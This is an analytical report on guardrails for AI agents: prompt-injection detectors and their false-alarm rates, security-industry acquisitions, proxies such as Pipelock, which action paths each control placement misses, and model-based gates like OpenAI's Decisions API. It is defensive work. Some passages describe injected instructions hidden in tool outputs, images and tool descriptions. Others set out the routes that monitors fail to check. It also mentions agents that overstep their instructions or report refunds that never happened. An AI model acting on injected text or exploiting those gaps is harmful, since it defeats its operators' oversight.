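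Suppose the advertised figures are right, and the retailer's agents check a million texts, 100 of which are attacks. The detector catches 98 of the attacks. It also flags 0.5% of the 999,900 harmless texts, which is about 5,000 false alarms. Only about 2% of the roughly 5,100 alerts are therefore real attacks.

If *p* is the share of texts that are attacks, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of alerts that are real is *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When attacks are rare, false alarms outnumber real ones, even if *f* is small.

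| Attacks per million texts | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98 | 2 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 980 | 20 | 4,995 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 9,800 | 200 | 4,950 | 66% |
| 100,000 | 98,000 | 2,000 | 4,500 | 96% |

Half of the alerts are real when about one text in 200 is an attack. A public chat window might reach that rate during a wave of fraud, but an agent that reads only the company's own records probably never will. When attacks are rare, reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the last few attacks. With 100 attacks per million texts, detecting every attack would add two catches and leave the share of real alerts at about 2%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise that share to 9%.

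A detector can still be worth using when only 2% of its alerts are real, depending on what an alert costs. In the first row of the table, each attack caught comes with about 51 false alarms. If clearing each one takes $2 of an employee's time, the retailer pays about $102 per attack caught. That is poor value if the agent can only pay refunds of up to $100, but very good value if an attack could leak the customer database. The retailer could save the staff time by automatically dropping every flagged text, but it would lose about one legitimate message in 200.

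False alarms also add up over an agent's run. If each check has a 0.5% false alarm rate, a task that needs 20 checks has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. So a rate that sounds negligible for a chatbot can be a nuisance for an agent that reads dozens of documents.

### What independent testers found

Outside researchers have struggled to check the vendors' numbers. Palit and Woods (2025), in *Evaluating the efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions*, searched for security tools in 2024 and found 13, nine of them proprietary. They tested seven, including only three of the proprietary tools, because the owners of the other six did not take part. Their test set had 379 malicious and 121 harmless prompts, written or generated for four imagined applications such as a personal-finance chatbot. They also used a public set from the company Deepset.

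Lakera Guard was one of the two best tools overall, but its detection rate was well below 98% in every test. It caught 50% of the malicious prompts when the researchers sent them alone, and falsely flagged 5.7% of the harmless ones. When they added the application's own instructions to each prompt, it caught 71%, and false alarms rose to 14%. The rise in false alarms may partly reflect the integration mistake that Lakera warns about. On Deepset's dataset, Lakera Guard again caught 71%, with only 0.7% false alarms. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield caught between 36% and 48% across the three tests, and CalypsoAI's product caught between 30% and 44%.

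The product has presumably changed since then. The test's 121 harmless prompts are also too few to check a claimed false-alarm rate of 0.5%, because a single false alarm would make the rate 0.8%. The test is more useful for showing how much a detection rate depends on the choice of attacks. With the application's instructions included, Lakera Guard stopped every prompt from one automated attack generator but let through 83% of those from another.

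Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), none of whom works for a guardrail vendor, ran a newer and larger test of 33 systems from 17 developers in *BELLS-O*. On two public sets of prompt injections, Lakera Guard caught 95.6%, close to the advertised rate, but it also flagged 14.4% of the harmless texts. In a separate test, it flagged 20.3% of 300 everyday requests. It did worst on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak (an attempt to talk a model out of its safety rules), flagging 81.9%. Some companies would want those requests flagged, since few honest customers write that way.

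Waibl and colleagues used the default policy, which Lakera tells evaluators not to do, so their results don't refute a false-positive rate of 0.5% at a milder setting. But a milder setting would also catch fewer attacks, and Check Point's announcement doesn't say whether the 98% and the 0.5% come from the same setting and the same texts. The results do apply to customers who keep the default policy. At the rates in the test, a million checks with 100 attacks among them would produce about 144,000 false alarms, and one alert in 1,500 would be real.

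PIGuard, a free detector, did better in the same test, catching 92.1% of the injections with false alarms on only 0.3% of harmless texts. But the test covered prompts, not the order records, calendar entries and confirmations that an agent gets back from its tools, so it does not show whether a retailer could safely save money by using PIGuard instead.

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested 15 open detectors on such tool outputs, but could not test commercial services like Lakera's. Liu used two sets of simulated agent tasks, one covering office work, travel and banking, and the other covering customer service for a retailer and an airline. Each task comes with a list of the correct tool calls. Liu ran those calls without a model, so the outputs were certain to be harmless, then planted attacks in the data and ran the calls again.

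The table shows five of the detectors. A task counts as blocked if the detector, at its default threshold, flags any of the task's harmless outputs. Liu measured the share of attacks caught with each detector's threshold set to flag 1% of harmless outputs.

| Detector | Office, travel and banking: tasks blocked | Attacks caught | Customer service: tasks blocked | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
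| Horizon-Labs | 0% | 82% | 2% | 100% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version (Meta) | 2% | 69% | 0% | 58% |
| Prismor | 18% | 72% | 68% | 15% |
| PIGuard | 60% | 2% | 21% | 53% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 69% | 0.5% | 80% | 10% |

PIGuard was very accurate in the test by Waibl and colleagues, but it would have stopped most of the office tasks. For example, it classified a tool's message saying "Password updated" as an attack with very high confidence. The detectors' false-alarm rates on ordinary emails and web pages didn't predict their rates on tool outputs, so a vendor's false-alarm rate for chat messages is a poor guide to how a detector will perform in an agent.

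Liu's explanation is that a detector works on texts with the same form as its training data. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 attack instructions in the customer-service test, but as short prompts. When the instructions were inside a tool's output, PIGuard caught 52% of those 53, compared with 56% of the nine that weren't in its training data. Horizon-Labs, which did best, was trained on documents and tool outputs with planted instructions. The evidence for this explanation comes from only two detectors, because the developers of the others don't publish enough of their training data to check.

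Detectors have improved quickly. *PromptShield* (2025), which proposes a competing detector, found that Meta's original Prompt Guard caught 23% of injections with 2.9% false positives. In Liu's customer-service test, the original caught 3%, and the larger version of its successor caught 58%. But all of these studies use fixed sets of attacks, and attackers who adapt to a detector evade it much more often than fixed attacks do.

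The retailer should test a detector on its own agent's tool outputs and count how many tasks the detector would have stopped. Lakera's guide also recommends testing on the customer's own data. A small company may not be able to do all this work, but a vendor could reduce it by publishing both error rates at each sensitivity level.

### Who bought whom

Check Point was one of many established security companies that entered this market by buying start-ups. Forrester's *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* counts eight such deals in 18 months. The table uses Forrester's prices except for Lakera, for which Check Point has since published its own figure.

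| Buyer | Start-up | Price | Basis of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | $650 million | Forrester, not marked as an estimate |
| Cisco | Robust Intelligence | About $500 million | Estimate |
| Cato Networks | Aim Security | $300–350 million | Estimated range |
| CrowdStrike | Pangea | $260 million | Press report |
| SentinelOne | Prompt Security | About $250 million | Estimate |
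| Check Point | Lakera | About $190 million | Buyer's accounts, net cash |
| F5 | CalypsoAI | $180 million | Forrester, not marked as an estimate |
| Tenable | Apex Security | About $105 million | Estimate |

These prices total a little under $2.5 billion. Snyk, which sells tools for securing code, also bought Invariant Labs, another Zurich start-up, in June 2025 for an undisclosed price.

The estimates may be well off. Forrester and SecurityWeek both put Lakera's price at about $300 million, but Check Point (2026) later reported a net cash figure of about $190 million in its annual results. The two figures may not measure the same thing, because a net cash figure leaves out Lakera's own cash and might leave out later payments to its staff. Still, a $110 million gap on one deal is a reason not to read much into the total.

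Even at the lower price, Lakera sold for about six times what it had raised. Pangea had raised about $27 million and sold for nearly ten times that, if the Wall Street Journal's report of $260 million is right. CrowdStrike announced its purchase of Pangea on the same day Check Point announced its purchase of Lakera, and advertised similar numbers, claiming to block up to 99% of malicious prompts in under 30 milliseconds.

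Forrester thinks the buyers wanted specialist staff and a quick product, and above all didn't want to be the only big vendor with nothing to offer on AI. It says the start-ups faced tight customer budgets and the expense of meeting each country's rules on where data and staff must be. This seems plausible, and it suggests that a high price is weak evidence of a good detector, since a company afraid of being left behind may pay well for an average one.

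In February 2026, Check Point announced that it was acquiring three start-ups: Cyata, which finds and controls the AI agents in a company; Cyclops, which tracks a company's computers and software; and Rotate. SecurityWeek cites a report in the newspaper Calcalist that the three cost about $150 million together, including $85 million for Cyclops, which would leave about $65 million for Cyata and Rotate. SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026) reports that Anaconda, which supplies software to data scientists, bought Enkrypt AI in August to add security and compliance checks. AI labs have become buyers too. OpenAI bought Promptfoo, a company that tests AI applications for weaknesses.

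### The next start-ups

Investors are still funding new companies. AIR Security announced $50 million in funding in September 2026, according to Townsend (2026) in *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*. Its firewall checks the add-ons an agent uses, such as plugins and MCP servers, for malicious instructions and excessive permissions. Rein Security raised $25 million in October, bringing its total to $35 million. Wheatley (2026), in *Rein Security raises $25M to rein in insecure AI agents*, describes software that runs beside the agent and learns its normal behaviour to detect departures from it.

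Pretxt started in November with a much smaller sum, $5 million. It compares an agent's actions with the company's rules and intervenes when the agent deviates from them. Many monitoring tools use a second language model to judge the agent. Pretxt's founders rejected this as slow, expensive and prone to guesswork, and built an engine that *With $5M in funding, Pretxt launches runtime oversight layer* (Wheatley, 2026) calls "near-deterministic". Pretxt says the engine is up to 60 times faster.

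None of the three mainly sells a service that scores texts for signs of an attack, as Lakera did. This may be because the security suites now include one and good free detectors exist, though three companies are too few to prove a trend. The newer approaches also face the base-rate problem. An agent may depart from its normal behaviour because of an attack, but it probably does so far more often because a customer asked for something unusual. AIR Security may have an easier task, since it can examine an add-on once before the agent uses it, and a company installs far fewer add-ons than it receives messages.

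### Whether bundling helps the buyer

For many companies, the main benefit of the acquisitions is that they no longer have to choose a detector. Forrester expects functions such as prompt filtering to be built into the firewalls and device-protection products that companies already use, so their security teams won't have to assemble separate tools. Check Point says it protects more than 100,000 organisations. Most of them would probably never have bought a detector from a Zurich start-up, and even a mediocre one, if switched on, will protect them better than none. A large owner is also less likely to run out of money and stop updating the software. Forrester cautions that integration takes time, so customers may have to wait for these benefits.

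The case against bundling is that it makes a poor detector harder to notice and drop. While Lakera was independent, customers could compare its detector with rivals and leave if it disappointed them. A company that gets the detector as part of a suite will probably decide whether to renew based on the firewall. The vendor then has less reason to spend money on reducing false alarms, and the customer may not know what the detector costs. Of the nine proprietary tools that Palit and Woods identified in 2024, five came from start-ups that larger security companies have since bought (Lakera, CalypsoAI, Robust Intelligence, Aim and Prompt Security).

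Outside scrutiny of these companies was already poor when they were independent. Palit and Woods began their test before most of the purchases, and most of the nine vendors did not take part. Start-ups are also not impartial judges of one another. Waibl and colleagues point to a comparison of 24 systems by a guardrail vendor whose own products top most of the categories. Lakera's sale didn't end independent testing, since Waibl and colleagues used Lakera Guard's free tier and published their results months after the deal closed.

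Bundling is likely to help companies that would otherwise have no detector, and it does the most harm if a vendor stops selling its detector separately. Researchers would then have to buy the whole suite to test the detector, and might need the vendor's permission to publish their results. Forrester advises customers to ask whether AI security will come bundled or separately, and to press for clear terms on service levels, support and pricing. A large customer could also ask for the detector's error rates at the setting it plans to use, and for the right to share its own test results. A small retailer has little power to negotiate such terms and will mostly depend on tests that others publish.

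## Pipelock and other proxies in the agent's traffic

Lakera Guard checks only the text that a retailer's code sends to it. An agent's traffic passes through a proxy, so the proxy can also check requests that the retailer's developers never thought to submit. Pipelock is a free, open-source proxy developed by Joshua Waldrep, who calls it an agent firewall. Help Net Security's *Pipelock* describes it as a single program of roughly 20 megabytes, released under the Apache 2.0 licence.

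Pipelock's documentation, reproduced on Glama, a directory of MCP servers, is franker than most about what the product can't do. Waldrep's comparisons of the market call for more caution. A table in the documentation compares Pipelock with a scanner, a sandbox and a kernel tool, and one row lists the sandbox as having no process sandbox. Waldrep chose the table's ten rows, and only Pipelock gets a favourable entry in all of them.

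### How traffic reaches the proxy

Suppose the retailer also has its customer-service agent read manufacturers' websites to find out whether a broken kettle is still under warranty. The developer changes a standard setting so that the agent's software sends its web requests to Pipelock, which forwards them and passes back the replies. If the order-lookup tool runs on an MCP server, the developer also changes the command that starts the server, so that Pipelock starts it and relays messages between it and the agent.

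Most websites encrypt their traffic. Pipelock can check where an encrypted connection is going, but it can check the contents only if the retailer turns on interception. Pipelock then decrypts each request, scans it and encrypts it again. This works only if the retailer has installed Pipelock's certificate on the agent's machine.

These settings specify where the agent's software should send its traffic, but they don't close the other routes. The documentation therefore tells customers to block direct connections, for example by running the agent in a private network whose only exit is Pipelock. The agent still holds the retailer's passwords and keys, but it can reach the internet only through Pipelock, which does not store the keys.

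### What Pipelock scans

In outgoing traffic, Pipelock mainly looks for secrets. It has 65 built-in patterns for secrets such as access keys and financial account numbers, and it also flags strings that look too random to be ordinary language, as keys usually do. Some patterns also check a calculation. For example, the last digit of a payment card number depends on the other digits, and only one in ten random numbers of the right length passes this check, so Pipelock can ignore most order numbers that look like card numbers. It can block a request that contains a secret or replace the secret with a labelled placeholder.

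Patterns work better for private data with a fixed format, such as a card number, than for free text, such as a note saying that a named customer is too ill to return a kettle.

Pipelock uses 34 patterns to scan returning web pages and tool results for injected instructions. These patterns are fixed, unlike Lakera's trained model, so the retailer can look up which one matched, but an attack in unfamiliar words may match none. Pipelock can block the text, remove the suspicious part, ask a person or just issue a warning. The default preset warns, although a core set of checks can still block. The retailer will probably have to change the settings if it wants to stop injected instructions and not only be warned about them.

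An MCP server sends the agent a description of each tool, which the model reads, so a malicious description can work as a prompt injection. Pipelock scans these descriptions for hidden instructions and flags any that change during a session. It also has 30 built-in rules for dangerous tool calls and ten patterns for suspicious sequences, such as reading credentials and then sending data out. The retailer would still have to write its own refund limit, as it would with a policy engine.

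Pipelock can't read the photos that customers often attach to complaints about a kettle. In *What Pipelock Inspects, And What Tool Policy Inspects Instead*, Waldrep says it can't read audio or video either, and estimates that reading the text in every uploaded image would increase the proxy's processing load about tenfold. Waldrep concedes that "we scan everything" is false for some kinds of attack, and recommends rules on the tool calls that create or send images. Such a rule could stop an agent from taking a screenshot of the customer database, but it wouldn't stop instructions in a customer's photo from reaching the agent.

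### The signed record

Pipelock can write a receipt for each action it handles, with the verdict, the policy in force and the check that decided the verdict. It signs each receipt and links it to the previous one, so an auditor with the matching public key can detect later changes. Blocked requests produce receipts, but the customer has to turn on a setting to require one for every allowed request. A retailer should turn it on, since any refund sent by mistake will be among the allowed requests.

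The value of a signature depends on who holds the key. Waldrep's *Mediator Receipts* points out that if the agent signs its own record, an attacker who controls the agent can influence what it signs. Pipelock signs in a separate process. The agent can't reach the key if the retailer runs the two under different user accounts or in separate containers, but that protection disappears if they share an account. The receipts are useful for investigating a compromised agent, but they are less persuasive in a dispute between the retailer and a customer, because the retailer controls the key even when the agent can't reach it. Waldrep plans to add signing by an outside party but had not released it at the time of writing.

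A receipt also doesn't show whether anything happened outside Pipelock, or whether an approved refund succeeded. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) describes another MCP proxy that records whether each call succeeded, failed, was invalid or crashed, then compares the agent's reply with that record. This could catch an agent that tells a customer about a refund that never went through. In a test on 60 live replies, the proxy caught 25 of the 26 unsupported claims but also flagged 13 of the 34 sound replies, which is probably too many for a busy help desk.

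Auditing would be easier if products shared a format. *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026) proposes one, but it is still a working draft, published through the IETF, the internet's main standards body.

### Wrappers inside the application

Arcjet, whose control can pause a refund for approval, works inside the retailer's application. A developer wraps the refund function in Arcjet's code, much as with Microsoft's `govern`. Waldrep told Help Net Security that such controls work only while the agent keeps calling them. This is a little unfair, because the harness calls the function, and a model that has only the wrapped version can't choose another. The greater weakness is that many tools can't be wrapped.

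According to Arcjet's *OpenAI Agents security guide*, Arcjet's wrapper for the OpenAI Agents SDK, OpenAI's kit for building agents, covers only functions that the customer's own developers wrote. It doesn't cover OpenAI-hosted tools, MCP servers, handoffs to other agents, agents used as tools, or computer and shell tools. It also can't be used with OpenAI's Realtime and Sandbox features.

A proxy covers only some of these. The table applies both products' documentation to the retailer's agent. The entries for Pipelock assume that the retailer has routed the traffic through it, blocked direct connections and turned on interception.

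| Action | Arcjet's wrapper | Pipelock |
|---|---|---|
| Refund through the retailer's own function | Checks the call before the function runs | Checks the web request that the function sends |
| Order lookup on an MCP server | No check | Checks the request and the reply |
| Web search with a tool that OpenAI hosts | No check | Checks only the retailer's traffic with OpenAI |
| Command on the retailer's own machine | No check | Checks only the network traffic that results |
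| Handoff to another agent in the same program | No check | No check of the handoff itself |

A wrapper can use information from outside the request, such as the customer's identity from the retailer's login system, whereas a proxy has only what the request contains. Arcjet's wrapper also blocks the function by default if Arcjet's service is unavailable. Arcjet's separate check on incoming messages lets them through in that case, unless the developer adds code to handle the failure.

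Arcjet's *OpenAI Agents agent guard* advertises policy across "every action, prompt, and tool call", then lists the exceptions further down the page. The two don't strictly contradict each other, because the claim is about Arcjet's whole platform and the exceptions are about one connector. But a buyer who reads only the first paragraph could easily assume that the connector covers everything. Most vendors don't publish their exceptions so clearly.

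### Measuring coverage from the operating system

The 15 paths in the guardscope study by Toyoda and colleagues give a way to test such claims. The study compares eight options for where a company might put a control, including having none.

The software replays a fixed list of actions through a real harness, with no model involved, so every run is the same. It then compares the control's log with the kernel sensor's record. If the sensor recorded an action that the control never evaluated, the action counts as bypassed. If something outside the policy, such as a network block, stopped the action, it counts as prevented. Before each run, the software confirms that the control refuses an action it should refuse, because a control that was still starting up would appear to have gaps.

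The table shows how many paths each placement should check, according to the paper's analysis. The last column counts paths where the answer depends on the installation.

| Placement of the control | Checked | Prevented | Depends on the installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gateway for tool servers on the network | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| The same gateway, with direct connections blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 |
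| The same again, with local tool servers routed through it | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| The harness's own permission system | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Permission system plus a gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Policy engine inside the harness | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Operating-system kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 |

Guardrails placed anywhere above the kernel miss five kinds of action. These include direct file reads and writes by the agent's software, and requests that a tool server sends back to the agent. The others involve work that other programs do on the agent's behalf or that continues after a call has ended. Buying a second product of the same type doesn't cover these actions. For example, adding a gateway to a permission system lets the retailer inspect tool calls in more detail, but the number of checked paths stays at five.

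The experimental results matched the analysis, but the four paths tested included only one of these five, direct file operations. The researchers also tried a second harness in one placement and got the same results, which is some evidence that the gaps come from the placement rather than from a particular harness.

No product in the study reached the kernel maximum of 13. The one kernel control that Toyoda and colleagues ran missed a direct network message as well as the tool calls, and it loaded on only one of the three kernel versions they tried. They recommend combining a kernel control with one inside the harness, since each can check actions that the other can't. A retailer may find it cheaper to remove abilities that its agent doesn't need. For example, an agent that only looks up orders and pays refunds doesn't need to write files or start other programs. If it can't do either, the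 retailer doesn't need a control to check those actions.

### What "every action" depends on

The enforcement part of Microsoft's free toolkit fits three rows in the table. It can check one path or three, depending on which tool servers the retailer routes through it, and direct connections stay open unless the retailer blocks them. Whether a product controls every action therefore depends as much on how the deployer connects it as on the product itself. Maxwell states the same condition for Epistemic Guard, which covers all tool traffic only if the agent has no channel outside the proxy.

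Some suppliers do more of the network setup themselves. NVIDIA's *What Is the Best Way to Prevent an AI Assistant From Making* (2026) describes a product that combines rules at a gateway with a container that can connect to the network only through that gateway. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, which writes code for customers, runs behind a firewall that limits its internet access by default. GitHub can set up that firewall once for all its customers, whereas each retailer that builds its own agent has to set one up correctly itself.

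A buyer should ask which actions the product won't check in the set-up the buyer plans to use, and what the buyer has to block or reroute to make the vendor's claim true. The answers can go out of date, because a developer who adds a tool may open a path that the proxy doesn't cover, and the vendor would have no way of knowing. Pipelock includes a command that reports which of the chosen protections the installation can enforce, and another that tests whether direct connections still work. Running both after every change would be more useful than a vendor's promise.

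### Could published coverage tests become normal?

Toyoda and colleagues want developers to publish which paths their products inspect, with the kernel record as proof. The guardscope code is public, and each run records the exact versions it used, so a rival or a customer could repeat a vendor's test.

Something similar already exists on a small scale. *Lakera AI*, a page from the makers of the popular open-source gateway LiteLLM, lists the types of request in which Lakera's detector screened the text and names the gateway version tested. It says that MCP tool calls and messages between agents fall outside the verified coverage, and it reports a case in which flagged text still reached the model. Pipelock also publishes a set of test attacks that anyone can run against any product, although these test detection more than coverage.

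Commercial incentives mostly discourage vendors from publishing such a table. A vendor that honestly answers "no" in ten of 15 rows will look worse than a competitor that publishes nothing and advertises control of every action. Results also depend on the installation, so vendors would be tempted to publish only their best result. A good score could also mislead, since a product that inspects 13 paths badly may be less useful than one that inspects tool calls well.

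Large customers could change those incentives by refusing to buy products without a coverage table. One of the paper's three authors works at the bank Standard Chartered, a sign of some interest among such customers. AMTSO could also add coverage to its testing guidelines, or a certification scheme could require it. Coverage tables will probably spread first among open-source gateways, whose code anyone can already inspect, and much more slowly among the big security suites.

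### The price of a single checkpoint

Pipelock's scanning, blocking and receipts are free. Paid plans, which AlternativeTo's *Pipelock* lists at $49 to $999 a month, add central management and separate policies for each agent. Many companies will spend more on staff time than on the plan, because staff must install certificates, close other network routes and deal with false alarms.

The delay is small for most uses. By Pipelock's figures, an older version takes about 0.03 milliseconds to check a web address and 8 milliseconds to scan a 10-kilobyte page, which a customer waiting several seconds for a model's answer won't notice. Capacity could be more of a problem. In a test of version 3.7.0 that required a receipt for every request, Pipelock handled 333 requests a second on a six-core laptop processor and lost no receipts in a million requests. That is ample for one retailer, but a company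 with thousands of busy agents would need to run several copies.

A proxy can also concentrate secrets in one place. Pipelock doesn't store the agent's keys, but with interception on, any key in a request passes through it in readable form. Other designs keep the keys in the proxy. Nous Research's *Egress proxy internals* explains how an optional proxy adds the real credentials to outgoing requests from the company's agent. Companies also use LiteLLM to manage their keys for many models. Storing keys in the proxy protects them from a compromised agent, but anyone who breaks into the proxy may get all of them at once.

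LiteLLM had three serious security problems in 2026. In March, attackers published two malicious versions of its Python package, which searched the machines they ran on for passwords and cloud keys. The malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), which traces the attack to an earlier compromise of Trivy, a security scanner. Customers who used the official container image were not affected. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026) reports estimates that the attack may have exposed more than 2,500 organisations, though researchers disagree widely about the scale. Much of the stolen data came from systems that build and test software, so the attack is better evidence of the danger of installing any popular package than of a danger particular to proxies.

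The other two problems were flaws in LiteLLM itself, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting both. One, in the code that checks customers' keys, gave access to the proxy's database (Paganini, 2026, *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM*). The other let attackers run commands (Help Net Security, *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)*). A company that adds a proxy for safety therefore has to patch it quickly, probably faster than it patches the agents behind it.

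Finally, if every request must go through one proxy, a fault there stops every agent. Pipelock blocks traffic by default when a scan times out or it can't read a message. It also has an emergency stop with seven triggers, any one of which blocks traffic. In the enterprise version, one trigger is a policy that has gone too long without an update, so a failure in the central management server could eventually halt agents that were working normally. The retailer can run a spare copy of the proxy or let traffic through unchecked during an outage. For refunds, it would do better to send customers to a human employee until the proxy works again.

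## OpenAI's Decisions API and checks sold by the labs

Some questions about an agent's next step need more judgement than a written rule or text pattern can supply. Suppose the retailer has a second agent that maintains its website, and that agent is about to delete a folder to free up space. Whether this is safe depends on what the folder contains. The retailer's software could ask another language model, but a full written answer may take several seconds. OpenAI's Decisions API is faster because the model only chooses or scores answers that the developer fixed in advance.

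OpenAI released the Decisions API in beta on 6 October 2026 and made it generally available on 22 October, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). It runs on GPT-6 Luna, one of the company's cheaper models. OpenAI promotes it for all kinds of small decisions, such as where to send a support ticket, so developers who want a guardrail have to build one on top of it.

### Three kinds of question

The developer sends text, images or structured data as evidence, with up to 400 questions about it. *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a news site's summary of the launch, describes three types of question. A yes-or-no question, which OpenAI calls a "predicate", returns the probability that a condition is true. A choice question returns one of the developer's options. A score question rates the evidence against ordered levels, such as low, medium and high risk.

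One request can mix all three. In an example from Ganglani (2026), in *OpenAI Decisions API Tutorial [2026]*, a customer writes that a package arrived with a shattered screen and asks for a refund. The developer uses one request to ask whether the customer is requesting a refund or return, which of four categories the problem falls into, and how severe it is. Asking these questions together is cheaper than making three calls because they share the same evidence.

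OpenAI charges $0.10 per million tokens of input, a tenth of that for text cached from an earlier request, and nothing for output. If each check sends 2,000 tokens, a million checks cost $200. Luna's ordinary input price is also $0.10, so the saving comes from the output, which normally costs $0.50 per million tokens. This may be why the finance company Ramp reported saving only 30% compared with ordinary Luna. Sierra, which makes customer-service agents, reported saving 90% compared with an earlier method it didn't describe.

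The Decisions API is up to ten times as fast as getting a written answer from Luna, according to OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026). Sierra says 95% of its calls to the API finish in under 280 milliseconds. That is thousands of times slower than Microsoft's rule check, but fast enough to run before most actions.

### A gate with two thresholds

Before the maintenance agent runs a command, the harness could send OpenAI the command, the task and a description of the server. It would ask whether the command could destroy or expose data that the retailer can't easily restore, and OpenAI would return the probability *p* that the answer is yes. The retailer's own code would run the command if *p* is low, refuse it if *p* is high and ask an engineer if it is in between.

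The retailer can work out both thresholds from three costs. Suppose a harmful command costs $500 on average, an engineer's time to review a command costs $5, and refusing a useful command costs $20 in delay. If *p* is the probability that a command is harmful, running it has an expected cost of $500*p*. Asking costs $5, assuming the engineer judges correctly. Refusing has an expected cost of $20(1 − *p*), because the retailer loses money only if the command was harmless.

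Running the command has a lower expected loss than asking when *p* is below 5/500, or 0.01, and refusing does when *p* is above 1 − 5/20, or 0.75. The table applies these thresholds to three commands with invented probabilities.

| Proposed command | *p* | Cost of running | Cost of asking | Cost of refusing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart the web server | 0.004 | $2.00 | $5.00 | $19.92 | Run |
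| Delete last year's log files | 0.20 | $100.00 | $5.00 | $16.00 | Ask |
| Delete the database backups | 0.93 | $465.00 | $5.00 | $1.40 | Refuse |

The lower threshold falls as the stakes rise. If a bad command could cost $50,000, the retailer should ask an engineer whenever *p* is above 0.0001. It would need tens of thousands of labelled commands to check whether scores that low are accurate, and few companies have them. When a command could do that much damage, a written rule that always requires approval is safer than a score. The gate is better suited to commands that can do only minor harm.

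Thresholds from other uses can be dangerous in guardrails. Ganglani suggests acting automatically on probabilities of 0.9 or more and sending those between 0.4 and 0.6 to a more expensive model. That is reasonable for sorting customers' messages, but a command with a 30% chance of causing harm would fall below the range sent to the more expensive model.

The reviewer in the middle band can also be a larger model. The documentation for *auto 1b*, a small open model that approves or denies tool calls, recommends this design because a wrong approval is far worse than a wrong denial. With a single threshold of 0.5, the model has a false-approval rate of 4.07% and a false-denial rate of 3.19%. A larger reviewer saves staff time, but it may make some of the same mistakes as the small model.

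### How far to trust the scores

Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, uses the Decisions API in much this way. Its agents write commands to fix problems, and the API scores the risk of those commands before they run. AJ Stuyvenberg, an engineer at the company, says the API had comparable accuracy to the available frontier models and was 40 times as fast, measured by the time within which 95% of calls finished.

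This figure comes from a customer, and OpenAI chose to publish it in its launch announcement. The speed is plausible, since a model that writes no explanation should be much faster. The accuracy claim is harder to use because the announcement doesn't give an error rate or the number of commands tested. A gap of two percentage points might count as "comparable" and still let through many more harmful commands. Box, which stores companies' documents, also reported unchanged accuracy in the announcement, but it tested only 30 insurance certificates.

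*How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Husain and Saha, 2026) reports an outside test of six decision models on 100 logs from an apartment-leasing agent. People had already labelled each log as a pass or a failure. A log could be a failure because the agent had not made a booking, for example. Each model estimated the probability of a failure in each log, and OpenAI's model separated the failures from the passes best.

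Husain and Saha wanted at least 80% of the flagged logs to be real failures and at least 80% of the failures to be flagged. Only three of the six models met both minimums at any threshold: OpenAI's, Perplexity's Decider and the larger of two models from Liquid. Those minimums make sense for an alert that staff will review later. A gate that missed one harmful command in five would be much less acceptable, and judging a command before it runs may be harder than finding a mistake in a finished log.

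The test also shows why developers should check the usual threshold of 0.5 before relying on it. Husain and Saha give the example of a model that scores every failure at 0.40 and every pass at 0.10. A threshold of 0.3 separates the two perfectly, but a threshold of 0.5 catches no failures. The retailer therefore needs labelled examples from its own agent, as it does with Lakera's detector.

### Jev, Decision-1 and the other labs

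The start-up TypeSafe released its decision model, Jev, before OpenAI released its Decisions API, which Willison (2026) calls "Jev-style" in *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*. Both offer the same three types of question and charge only for input. Jev costs 4.2 cents per million tokens, less than half OpenAI's price, but it can't read images. It was also one of the three models that missed Husain and Saha's minimums.

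Microsoft followed on 9 October with Decision-1. The company's announcement, *Microsoft-Decision-1* (Jaloza, 2026), says the model beats both general language models and other decision models on speed and quality. *Microsoft-Decision-1 available in Microsoft Foundry* (Nopanen, 2026) lists checking whether an agent's next step is safe to run as one of the model's uses. *Microsoft-Decision-1 as a judge in Foundry Evaluations* (Kim and Qardahji, 2026) explains that customers can also use it to grade agents after they have acted, for example on whether they followed a policy.

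Microsoft released an updated version, Decision-1.1, on 18 November. Microsoft also sells OpenAI's service on Foundry, according to its *Azure OpenAI Decisions API* (2026), so a customer there can compare the two without signing a new contract.

Google entered the market in November with the Gemini Decisions API. It runs on a dedicated model, Gemini Decision 1, which assigns a probability to each of the developer's options, according to AlternativeTo's *Google launches new Gemini Decisions API for better decision-making in AI applications* (2026). At least seven companies now sell decision models, including Perplexity, Liquid and Cloudflare.

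In March 2026, Anthropic added an "auto mode" to Claude Code, its coding agent, in which a second Claude model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it considers risky. Anthropic reported that this check wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of a small set of real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. Few vendors publish miss rates, and this one suggests that a model-based check works best as one layer among several.

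OpenAI also offers gpt-oss-safeguard, a free model that customers can run themselves. It released the model in October 2025, in two sizes, under the Apache 2.0 licence. The developer writes a policy in ordinary language, and the model reasons about how the policy applies to a given text, then returns a verdict with an explanation. A retailer can change the policy without retraining the model, keep its data on its own machines and continue using the model if it stops buying OpenAI's services.

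The reasoning makes gpt-oss-safeguard slower than a decision model, and the customer has to supply the hardware. OpenAI acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples could be more accurate. The model is mainly meant for moderating content, so a retailer that wanted to use it to judge server commands would have to test it on those first.

### What OpenAI leaves to the developer

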